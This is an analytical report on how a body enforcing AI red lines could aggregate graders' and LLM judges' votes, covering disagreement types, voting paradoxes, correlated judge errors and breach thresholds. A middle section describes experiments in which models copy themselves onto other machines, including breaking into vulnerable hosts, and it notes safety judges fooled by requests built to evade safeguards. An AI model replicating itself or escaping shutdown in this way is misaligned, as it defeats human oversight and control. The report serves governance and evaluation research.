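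Experts apply different standards even when the stakes are high. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes the disagreement among its experts as "framework-based and normative rather than demographic". If the same is true of weapons experts, a panel diverse in age and race could still miss this kind of disagreement by drawing all its members from one professional tradition. The body would do better to seek out experts known to apply different standards.

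The case for recording votes and reasons applies more strongly to catastrophic harm than the case for demographic balance does. A dissent about a weapons transcript may come from the only grader who understands the chemistry, or from someone with a different view of how much risk is tolerable, and the body needs the reasons to find out which. But it may have to publish the votes without the reasons, because an expert's explanation of why the model's answer fell short could reveal to a weapon-maker what was missing.

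## Whether a split is about facts, the rule or values

Majority vote and latent-truth models both assume that each item has one right answer. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement doubt this, at least for some items. Each view fits some splits, because a vote on whether a breach occurred combines several judgments, and only some of these have an answer that doesn't depend on who the graders are.

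### Three disagreements over one transcript

The nine graders who split 5 to 4 over the weapons transcript may disagree about what the model did. One side may think a laboratory step would fail, or that any good library has the same information. Such questions have right answers even if nobody on the panel knows them, so Condorcet's theorem and the Dawid-Skene model can apply, and better evidence can settle the disagreement.

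They may instead disagree about what the rule's words cover. Suppose all nine accept that the answer saved the user three weeks of reading, but only five count saved time as "substantial help". Whoever has the authority to interpret the rule can settle this, but a laboratory test can't. Once they choose a reading, later graders will have a right answer to find.

Graders may also disagree about how bad the outcome is. If the answer raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one grader may find that intolerable and another negligible. This shouldn't affect the finding, because a red line applies under any circumstances and the graders only have to say whether the model crossed it. But graders' values can affect how they read a word like "substantial", so a split over values can look like a split over wording, and the graders may not know which it is.

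On a factual question, a majority vote is evidence of the truth if the graders are competent and err independently. On a question of values, it shows only what most of the panel prefers, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to think a larger panel would be more correct.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive grading, which asks people to apply a stated rule whether or not they agree with it, from descriptive grading, which asks them what they think. When graders disagree in a prescriptive task, either somebody misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate, so something needs fixing. In a descriptive task, the disagreement may be exactly what the researchers wanted to measure, although it is hard to separate from carelessness.

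A finding of breach should come from prescriptive grading, since a developer can reasonably expect the body to apply the rule rather than the graders' opinions. But graders may not apply a rule just because they are told to. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
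|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people given none. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that graders with little guidance fall back on their own views. The rule that no AI system may give a user substantial help towards a mass-casualty weapon is about as long as a short definition. A panel given only that sentence may be giving its own opinions while believing that it is applying the rule.

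Experts on weapons might need less guidance, because they share training that Twitter users don't. The second group's high agreement also doesn't show that its guidelines were right. Aroyo and Welty found that detailed guidelines can make graders agree without improving their labels. For example, a body could get perfect agreement by defining "substantial" as "more than 500 words".

In an online exchange, a critic of the Global Call for AI Red Lines made the related complaint that almost none of the suggested red lines had a clear trigger. The critic thought AI systems had arguably crossed the weapons line already, and saw no obvious threshold for self-replication, since models just keep getting better at the tests. A defender replied that a technical body could set the thresholds and update them as the science changed. The defender argued that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can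 work with a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, even though a limit ten times higher or lower would have been just as defensible.

This is a good answer to the worry about clarity, since an arbitrary threshold can be clear. However, choosing 1 in 10,000 is also a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. If diplomats leave the number out of the treaty, the technical body will make that judgment for them. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least make the choice visible, so people can challenge it.

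Graders will still have to use their own judgment on some items, though, because guidelines can't cover every case. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

### Finding out which kind of split it is

The easiest check is to give graders the same item twice. Someone who changes their vote without learning anything new was either careless or close to undecided. Suppose a large pool of graders splits 5 to 4 on items like the weapons transcript. Two graders chosen at random will disagree 49% of the time (2 × 5/9 × 4/9). If graders who are asked again months later change their answers 10% of the time, inconsistency accounts for about a fifth of the disagreement (10/49), and stable differences between graders account for the rest.

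A body would need graders to regrade many items, since nine graders regrading one transcript would change only about one vote. Some graders will also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A stable difference could still be about facts, the rule or values, since a grader with no laboratory training, for example, will make the same factual mistake every time.

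Graders' reasons can help show what a split is about. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, the same people saw all the reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason.

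By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the reasons that their own writers rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three people accepted. Some of this increase was bound to happen, as it was when Jeon and colleagues filtered out disputed labels. The disagreement that remained is more informative. After the peer check, the average item still had 1.28 acceptable labels, so some items seem to have more than one defensible answer.

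The two checks can conflict. In one pair, the first sentence was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction because 5 cents isn't $5. They later rejected their own reason, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two of the other three people accepted it. A body that relied only on peers would have kept the mistake.

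The people in this study saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument and others because they were outnumbered. All four were computational linguists or students of the subject, so they would probably miss the same things. Even so, *VariErr* collects more useful information than a second vote would. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that two rounds of judgments from the same graders make it possible to separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between the graders.

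To find out whether a split is about the rule, the body can clarify the rule and have the graders vote again. Trying each reading in turn is better than announcing one. The nine graders could vote first on the assumption that saving time counts as substantial help, then on the assumption that only help unavailable in a library counts. If all nine vote breach on the first reading and no breach on the second, they agree about the transcript and disagree only about what the rule means. If they still split 5 to 4 on both readings, the split has another cause.

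The body can then fix the facts too, for example by telling graders to suppose that the answer doubles a novice's chance of success from a stated level, and asking whether this is too much. Graders who still disagree probably have different values. But people don't always accept the facts they are told to assume. A grader who privately thinks the instructions would work may keep voting on that basis.

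### Models with more than one answer key

With enough votes, a body can use statistics to look for different standards among its graders. In 1986 A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published the cultural consensus model for anthropologists who ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it estimates the answers and each person's reliability together. It also provides a way to check whether a single set of answers fits the data.

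In the yes-or-no version, grader *i* knows the answer with probability *D*ᵢ and otherwise guesses. If guesses are equally likely to be yes or no, graders *i* and *j* give the same answer with probability (1 + *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2. So two graders who each know the answer 80% of the time will match on 82% of items. If all graders share one answer key, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. By a common rule of thumb, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

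Suppose six graders share one answer key and three share another, and the keys differ on half the items. Two graders from the same group match on 82% of items. Two from different groups match on 82% of the items where the keys agree and 18% of those where they differ, or 50% overall. A model that assumes a single answer key would classify the three dissenters as guessers, even though guessers wouldn't match each other 82% of the time. In 2012 Royce Anders and Batchelder extended the model to sort people into groups and estimate a separate answer key for each.

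This is an improvement on treating every dissenter as unreliable, but it doesn't show that both answer keys are legitimate. Three graders who learned from the same mistaken manual, or who work for the same company, would also form a group. The body would still have to ask the graders for their reasons and then decide which answer key matches the treaty's meaning.

A different problem arises when one grader finds both answers defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. They divide variation in people's ratings into real differences of interpretation, errors, and the effect of making people pick one option when they find several reasonable.

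The votes alone may not show whether graders disagree about a case or think the rule doesn't decide it. A 5 to 4 split could come from five graders who think only "breach" is defensible and four who think only "no breach" is. It could also come from nine graders who all agree that the rule doesn't decide the case, five of whom happened to pick "breach". Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if graders never make errors, one can't work out what they thought from their forced choices unless the options cover every view a grader might hold.

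This can change which LLM judge is the best choice. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating options combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decision on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, Claude Sonnet matched on 55% and Mistral Small on 84%. The usual method of validation picked Claude Sonnet in both cases. These are old models, and the researchers assumed the 0% and 30% instead of measuring them, but the ranking of the judges depended on something the ratings didn't record.

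Graders need a third option, "both answers are defensible", and an instruction to use it whenever they believe that. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with the full set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Graders can choose the third option even though the enforcing body must still answer yes or no. If seven of nine graders on a panel choose it, they have found a fault in the rule.

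### Voting on each element

The body can also separate the questions before anyone votes. Suppose a breach of the treaty requires that the model gave substantial help (A) and that the help was not otherwise available (B). Three graders judge an answer as follows.

| | A: substantial help | B: not otherwise available | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader 2 | yes | no | no |
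| Grader 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each grader is consistent, the panel's majority findings are not. The panel finds by 2 to 1 that the help was substantial, by 2 to 1 that it was not otherwise available, and by 2 to 1 that there was no breach. This is the doctrinal paradox, which lawyers noticed in the decisions of courts with several judges. The panel finds a breach if it votes on the elements and applies the rule to the results, but not if it votes directly on the breach.

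More elements can make the conflict worse. If a breach requires three elements and a different three of the nine graders reject each one, every element passes by 6 to 3, yet all nine graders think there was no breach.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that meets three modest-looking requirements always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. The rule must work for any consistent set of individual judgments, treat graders alike, and decide each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, in the same way for all propositions.

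The three graders above show why. "A", "B" and "there was no breach" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats all graders alike and all propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. The panel contradicts itself in both cases. If the rule accepts them, the panel holds that both elements were present and that there was no breach. If the rule rejects them, the panel holds that neither element was present and that there was a breach.

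If a body votes on each element separately, it ignores what the graders think about the breach as a whole. If it votes only on the breach, it has no collective view of the elements, so it can't tell the developer which part of the rule the model broke. The body should choose a method before it sees any votes, because the two methods sometimes give different verdicts, and a chair who chose afterwards could then pick the verdict.

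Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz asked in 2006 which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer, assuming there is a right answer and Condorcet's conditions hold. They found that voting by element is always better at getting the right result for the right reasons. If only the result matters, it is usually better.

The table shows both sides of this for nine graders who are each right about each element 70% of the time. It assumes that all their errors are independent, including a single grader's errors on the two elements.

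| True state of the item | Vote by element is right | Vote on the breach is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements hold, so there is a breach | 81% | 48% |
| Only one element holds | 91% | 98% |
| Neither element holds | 99% | over 99.9% |

The direct vote misses more than half of real breaches because a grader has to be right about both elements to find one, and each grader is right about both only 49% of the time. For the same reason, it makes fewer false findings than the vote by element. If 5% of items are breaches and all the others have exactly one element, the vote by element is right 91% of the time and the direct vote 95%, the same as a body that never found a breach. For a rule about mass-casualty weapons, the extra breaches that voting by element catches are probably worth the extra false findings.

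Voting by element also lets the body assign each question to different graders. Experts can decide the facts, and whoever has authority to interpret the treaty can decide what "substantial" means.

The procedure does give graders a new way to vote strategically. Grader 2 thinks the help was substantial but that a library has the same information, so she sees no breach. Her honest yes vote on A helps produce a finding she rejects, and she can prevent it by voting no on both elements. The drafting of the elements also matters, because a breach finding requires all of them to pass and a developer would therefore want as many as possible.

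### Whether AI has crossed the self-replication line

The dispute over self-replicating AI shows how these distinctions apply to a real claim. Self-replication appears on many lists of red lines because people might be unable to shut down a system that can spread copies of itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported that two freely available models had already crossed this red line. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each model control of a computer and told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success if, without human help, the model had a separate, working copy of itself running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10.

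According to the same paper, OpenAI and Google had recently rated their own models at the lowest risk level. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up to the Fudan study, explains part of the difference. Earlier evaluations had tested separate skills needed for replication, whereas the Fudan tests covered the whole process.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests separate skills with its benchmark RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports that the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% on 11 of the benchmark's tests and that two models from summer 2025 scored above 60%. Models were good at the early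 stages but struggled with the later ones. The institute concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

There may be little factual disagreement between these results, even though they look contradictory. The Fudan models started with access to their own files and a computer powerful enough to run a second copy, so they didn't have to obtain weights or computing power. RepliBench includes those steps, and a high average on it can hide stages where a system is weak. If a system passes two stages 90% of the time and two stages 30% of the time, its average is 60%, but it would complete all four only about 7% of the time if the stages were independent. A system could easily succeed at the Fudan task and fail in the situation the institute was worried about.

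Much of the remaining disagreement is about the rule. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the copying by ordering it, but didn't assist once it had begun. Their models crossed the line if copying requires both approval and assistance, but the experiment didn't show a breach if the rule forbids only copying that has neither. The statement also covers the ability to copy, not just the act, and a system that copies itself on command may be able to do so without being told to.

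Other definitions are much more demanding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) places AI agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication. It reserves the red line for unauthorised replication that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure, and calls for infrastructure engineers and cybersecurity professionals to help make the final judgment. No laboratory experiment could show that a system had crossed that line, so the definition is a poor one for a body that wants to act before the disruption happens. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that success at copying is not the same as risk, and measures how often and how severely agents replicate out of control under realistic working pressures. Several of the more than 20 agents it tested showed high-risk behaviour.

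By 2026 the factual question had become easier to answer. In May Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that models could break into deliberately vulnerable machines, copy themselves there and start working replicas. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's best models on the whole process rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The researchers had again told the models to replicate. Outside experts mostly accepted the result but disputed its importance. One pointed out that moving a model's large files across a monitored network would be conspicuous, and several were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI spreading by itself.

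In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) extended the argument to small models and cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman, both Anthropic researchers, found that small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the process in a simulated network, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

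Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The researchers had disclosed some of these limits themselves. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they called their result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it, so it is debatable whether the system copied itself or only installed another model.

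Kurtzer and the researchers appear to agree on most of what happened in the experiment. They disagree about whether it counts as self-replication and, to some extent, about what it predicts. If nine cybersecurity experts voted on whether AI had crossed the red line, a 5 to 4 result would mostly show which definition each of them had in mind. Voting on each element of the definition separately would be more useful. On the 2026 evidence, a panel should probably find that some systems can complete the copying process on weakly defended machines when told to. It should not find from these experiments that they do so without instructions or can overcome ordinary defences. Whether the first finding amounts to a breach depends on what the governments adopting the red line want it to forbid.

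## Whether graders make the same mistakes

Suppose nine cybersecurity experts agree on one definition of self-replication, so they can disagree only about the facts. Their votes are evidence of the truth, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If all nine trust the same mistaken test report, their votes are no better evidence than one expert's vote would be.

Shared mistakes weaken any rule that counts or weights votes, because Condorcet's theorem and the usual reliability models assume independent errors. In the weapons case, nine independent votes for breach would make a breach practically certain, even with a prior of 5%. If all nine graders always made the same judgment, their votes would raise the odds only by a factor of 8, and the probability of a breach would be about 30%.

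### The effective number of votes

Most panels fall between these extremes. A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as its correlated ones. The usual formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. To find φ, one writes 1 for each item a grader got wrong and 0 for each one they got right, then averages the correlation between every pair of graders' lists. φ is 0 if the graders' errors are unrelated and 1 if all the graders err on exactly the same items.

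The formula comes from comparing variances. If each grader's errors have variance *v*, the average of *k* graders' errors has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, and the average of *m* independent graders' errors has variance *v*/*m*. The effective number of votes is the value of *m* that makes these two variances equal.

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. A hundred graders with the same correlation would have 2.5, and no panel of such graders could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the number of effective votes doesn't predict how often a majority will be right or mean that two or three judges could replace the whole panel.

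### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine LLM judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

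The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges who had the same error rates at each of three difficulty levels but voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty, at least as Kohli measured it, explained only 7% of the 22-point gap.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on over 99.9%. An enforcing body that treated these 9 to 0 votes as beyond dispute would have accepted a wrong verdict about one time in eleven.

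Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of inference questions and on pairs of chatbot responses, where judges had to pick the better one. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Accuracy-weighted vote | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
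| Inference, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting never closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote of the actual panel and that of independent judges, even though accuracy weighting used the answer key to set its weights. The best single judge often beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

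Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three inference sets, but the comparison is rough. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the hundred available, treating the people who gave them as interchangeable. The answer key was also the human majority, so if most people misread a sentence, their mistake counted as correct. This makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

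It may also make some defensible LLM answers look like shared errors. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on the response pairs, which had fixed answers (φ = 0.44). The tasks were mostly language inference, not judgments of harm, which is a more serious limitation for an enforcing body.

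### Shared errors about safety

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in far more models. It examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two graders who are both wrong about whether there was a breach will always agree.

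When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated the weaker ones, especially those from its own company, because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An LLM judge could similarly pass a dangerous answer because it has the same blind spot as the model that wrote the answer.

Hossain and colleagues tested more recent judges on safety data. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose one response from each of 300 pairs. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so the three had only 1.37 effective votes. Their majority was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

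*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels of AI responses to harmful requests. The responses came from four models, and many of the requests were written to get past the models' safeguards. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. They rated 1,437 of these harmful (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless (78.4%), although the paper swaps the two percentages.

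On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They would probably do better on ordinary chatbot traffic, since the first judge had removed most of the easy harmless cases from these samples. But many items that reach an enforcing body will also have been filtered this way. The labels are less relevant to the weapons rule, because people marked a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

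The judges also tended to be wrong on the same responses. Three of them were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. Shared blind spots could explain this gap, but so could a tendency to flag too much, even if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose four judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2. On a balanced sample, each would be right 55% of the time, but only about 20% of the time when the other three were wrong, because nearly all of those responses would be harmless. Whatever the cause, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong on some kinds of request.

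### When agreement looks like accuracy

Because Dawid and Skene's model infers accuracy from agreement, it can mistake a shared bias for reliability.

Suppose graders A, B and C are each right 80% of the time on breaches and non-breaches alike, and half of all items are breaches. C errs independently, but A and B always make the same mistakes, so they agree on every item. C agrees with them on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that assumes all three err independently will estimate that A and B are always right and that C is right 68% of the time. Collecting more votes from the same graders won't help, because these estimates fit the votes perfectly.

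*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains that fitting a latent class model in effect means choosing the "true" answers that make the graders look most accurate. One example uses data from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), in which 666 people took three hearing tests and a more authoritative one. From the three tests alone, the model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing and missed 15.9% of those with impaired hearing. Measured against the authoritative test, the real figures were 40.1% and 33.6%. A positive result on the first test therefore multiplied the odds of impairment by 1.7, not by the 6.5 that the model's estimates implied.

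Spencer also discusses 411 burglary and car-theft trials in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. An earlier latent-truth analysis had estimated that judges wrongly convicted none of the innocent defendants and acquitted 1.2% of the guilty ones. The first estimate had a standard error of 40 percentage points. The judge and jury in each trial had also heard the same evidence, so a lying witness who fooled both would have made both look more accurate.

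A body could add dependence to its model, but it may not be able to tell which graders depend on each other. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong assumption about dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the prior. When there are only a few tests, models with different assumptions may fit the data about equally well. Even so, a flawed model can be better than trusting one grader completely. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

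### What human experts share

None of these studies measured how often weapons experts make the same mistakes, but there are reasons to expect that they do. Experts who trained in the same laboratories may all believe that a certain step requires industrial equipment, and so all miss an answer that shows how to do it without any. Some breaches are also subtler than others, and all graders are more likely to miss those. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests can depend on each other either because they work in similar ways or because mild cases are harder for all of them to detect.

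Shared evidence is probably the most common reason graders make the same mistake. If the developer supplies an incomplete log, or a whistleblower selects the most alarming pages, nine experts who think independently can all err in the same direction because of what was left out.

Experts appointed by the same state may also share its interests. Suppose one state appoints five of the nine graders. The errors of those five have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and every other pair of graders has a correlation of 0.1. The average is 0.24, which gives 3.1 effective votes. That looks better than Kohli's panel, but the five form a majority and can decide every case. The body should look at the correlation for each pair as well as the average. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem when they altered an answer key so that one group of judges failed together. The panel's effective number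 of votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, although its majority vote became less reliable.

### Mixed panels and separate evidence

Choosing LLM judges from different companies seems to help little. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The most correlated pair in the full panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

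Mixing strong and weak models can work better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes on the safety pairs rose from 1.96 to 3.11, and the majority's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But weaker judges can also reduce accuracy by more than their independence adds. On a general set of response pairs, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Kohli suggests that panels combining people and LLMs might be more independent, but did not test one.

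No mix of graders will correct an error in evidence they all share, so the body needs separate evidence. One group could test a harmless stand-in for the disputed laboratory step while another searches libraries for the same information and a third reads the complete logs. Asking graders to think harder about the same transcript does not replace separate evidence. When Kohli had the LLM judges reason step by step, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94.

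### Models that include dependence

Statistical models can also allow for shared errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as the result of both the response's true quality and influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. The table shows how often different methods were right on two of the paper's datasets. The two versions of CARE make different statistical assumptions.

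| Method | Is the comment toxic? | Which response is safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Average score | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.5% | 54.8% |
| MACE | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9% | 73.1% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on toxicity but was close to chance on safety. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on both, although the older MACE model did slightly better on safety. CARE also has to identify which shared influence is quality, and by default it picks the strongest. If the judges' strongest shared tendency is to rate confident prose highly, CARE will treat that tendency as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-labelled examples when this is a risk.

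*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) instead adds a term for each pair of judges. If two judges often raise the same false alarms, their two votes for breach can count for less together than they would separately. With six LLM judges, this method was right about toxicity 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a weighted vote and 69% for a simple majority. The paper also proves that a method that assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges it has. But modelling the pairs takes a lot of data. For nine graders, the full model has 91 unknowns, compared with 19 in Dawid and Skene's, and the toxicity test used up to 3,000 unlabelled comments to estimate the model for six.

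### Known-answer items

Items with known answers are the most dependable remedy because they reveal which graders fail together. An NIH summary of Albert and Dodd's later work reports that knowing the answers for even a small percentage of cases kept the estimates from depending on how errors were assumed to be related. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error in an AI agent's estimated success rate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as three judges became more dependent. When people also labelled a random 10% of the agent's episodes, the error stayed below 0.01.

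A body can also test the whole panel as if it were a single grader, which avoids assuming independence. Suppose the nine graders judge 200 known breaches and 200 known non-breaches, and split 5 to 4 for breach on 20 of the breaches and 10 of the non-breaches. A 5 to 4 vote for breach then doubles the odds of a breach, whereas assuming independence multiplied them by 80. With a prior of 5%, the probability of a breach would be about 10%, not 81%. These counts are small, so the body would need to test many more items to estimate this multiplier precisely.

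The answer key also has to be independent of the graders. If experts from the same tradition write it, the key may contain the graders' shared mistakes, and the graders will score well despite them. Where possible, the answers should come from evidence other than expert opinion, such as an experiment that tests whether a comparable but harmless procedure works.

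## How many votes a finding should need

Even if the enforcing body has tested its panel on known answers and can turn any vote into a probability of breach, it still has to decide how high that probability must be to find a breach. The right level depends on how bad each kind of wrong finding would be. An 81% chance might justify switching off one chatbot feature for a month, but seem far too low for announcing that a company helped someone build a biological weapon.

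### From costs to a threshold

Let C_false be the cost of a false finding and C_missed the cost of a missed breach, each compared with getting the answer right. If the probability of a breach is *P*, finding a breach has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C_false, because the finding is wrong with probability 1 − *P*. Finding no breach has an expected cost of *P* × C_missed. The first is smaller whenever

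*P* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false finding and a missed breach are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false finding is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if a missed breach is nine times as bad, it is 10%.

Civil courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a threshold of 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction would be 10/11, or about 91%.

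### Solving the nine-grader example

The nine graders each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the prior probability of a breach is 5%. If their errors are independent, each grader who switches from "no breach" to "breach" multiplies the odds of a breach by 36, because a vote for breach has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a vote against has a ratio of 2/9. The probability of a breach therefore rises from about 10% with four votes for breach to 81% with five and 99% with six.

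A body that thinks a false finding is nine times as bad as a missed breach needs the probability of a breach to be above 90%, so it should require six votes. If it thinks a missed breach is nine times as bad, it only needs a probability above 10%, and four votes are just enough because they put it at 10.5%. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, it should require five votes. The original 5 to 4 vote is therefore a finding of breach in the last two cases but not in the first.

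The table shows how often each quota would go wrong if the panel judged 10,000 items, of which 500 were breaches.

| Votes needed | Missed breaches | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 79 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 43 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 131 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 433 | 0.00001 |

Raising the quota from five to six prevents about 8 false findings and adds about 33 missed breaches, so it is worth doing only if a false finding is more than 4.2 times as bad as a missed breach. Lowering it to four is worth doing only if a missed breach is more than 8.6 times as bad as a false finding. Governments whose views fall between those two ratios could disagree a good deal about how bad each error is and still agree on a quota of five.

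### What shared mistakes do to the quota

All of this assumes that graders err independently, which real panels seldom do. The nine LLM judges that Kohli tested carried only as much information as 2.18 independent votes. A crude correction is to multiply the logarithm of the panel's combined likelihood ratio by 2.18/9 before adding it to the prior log-odds.

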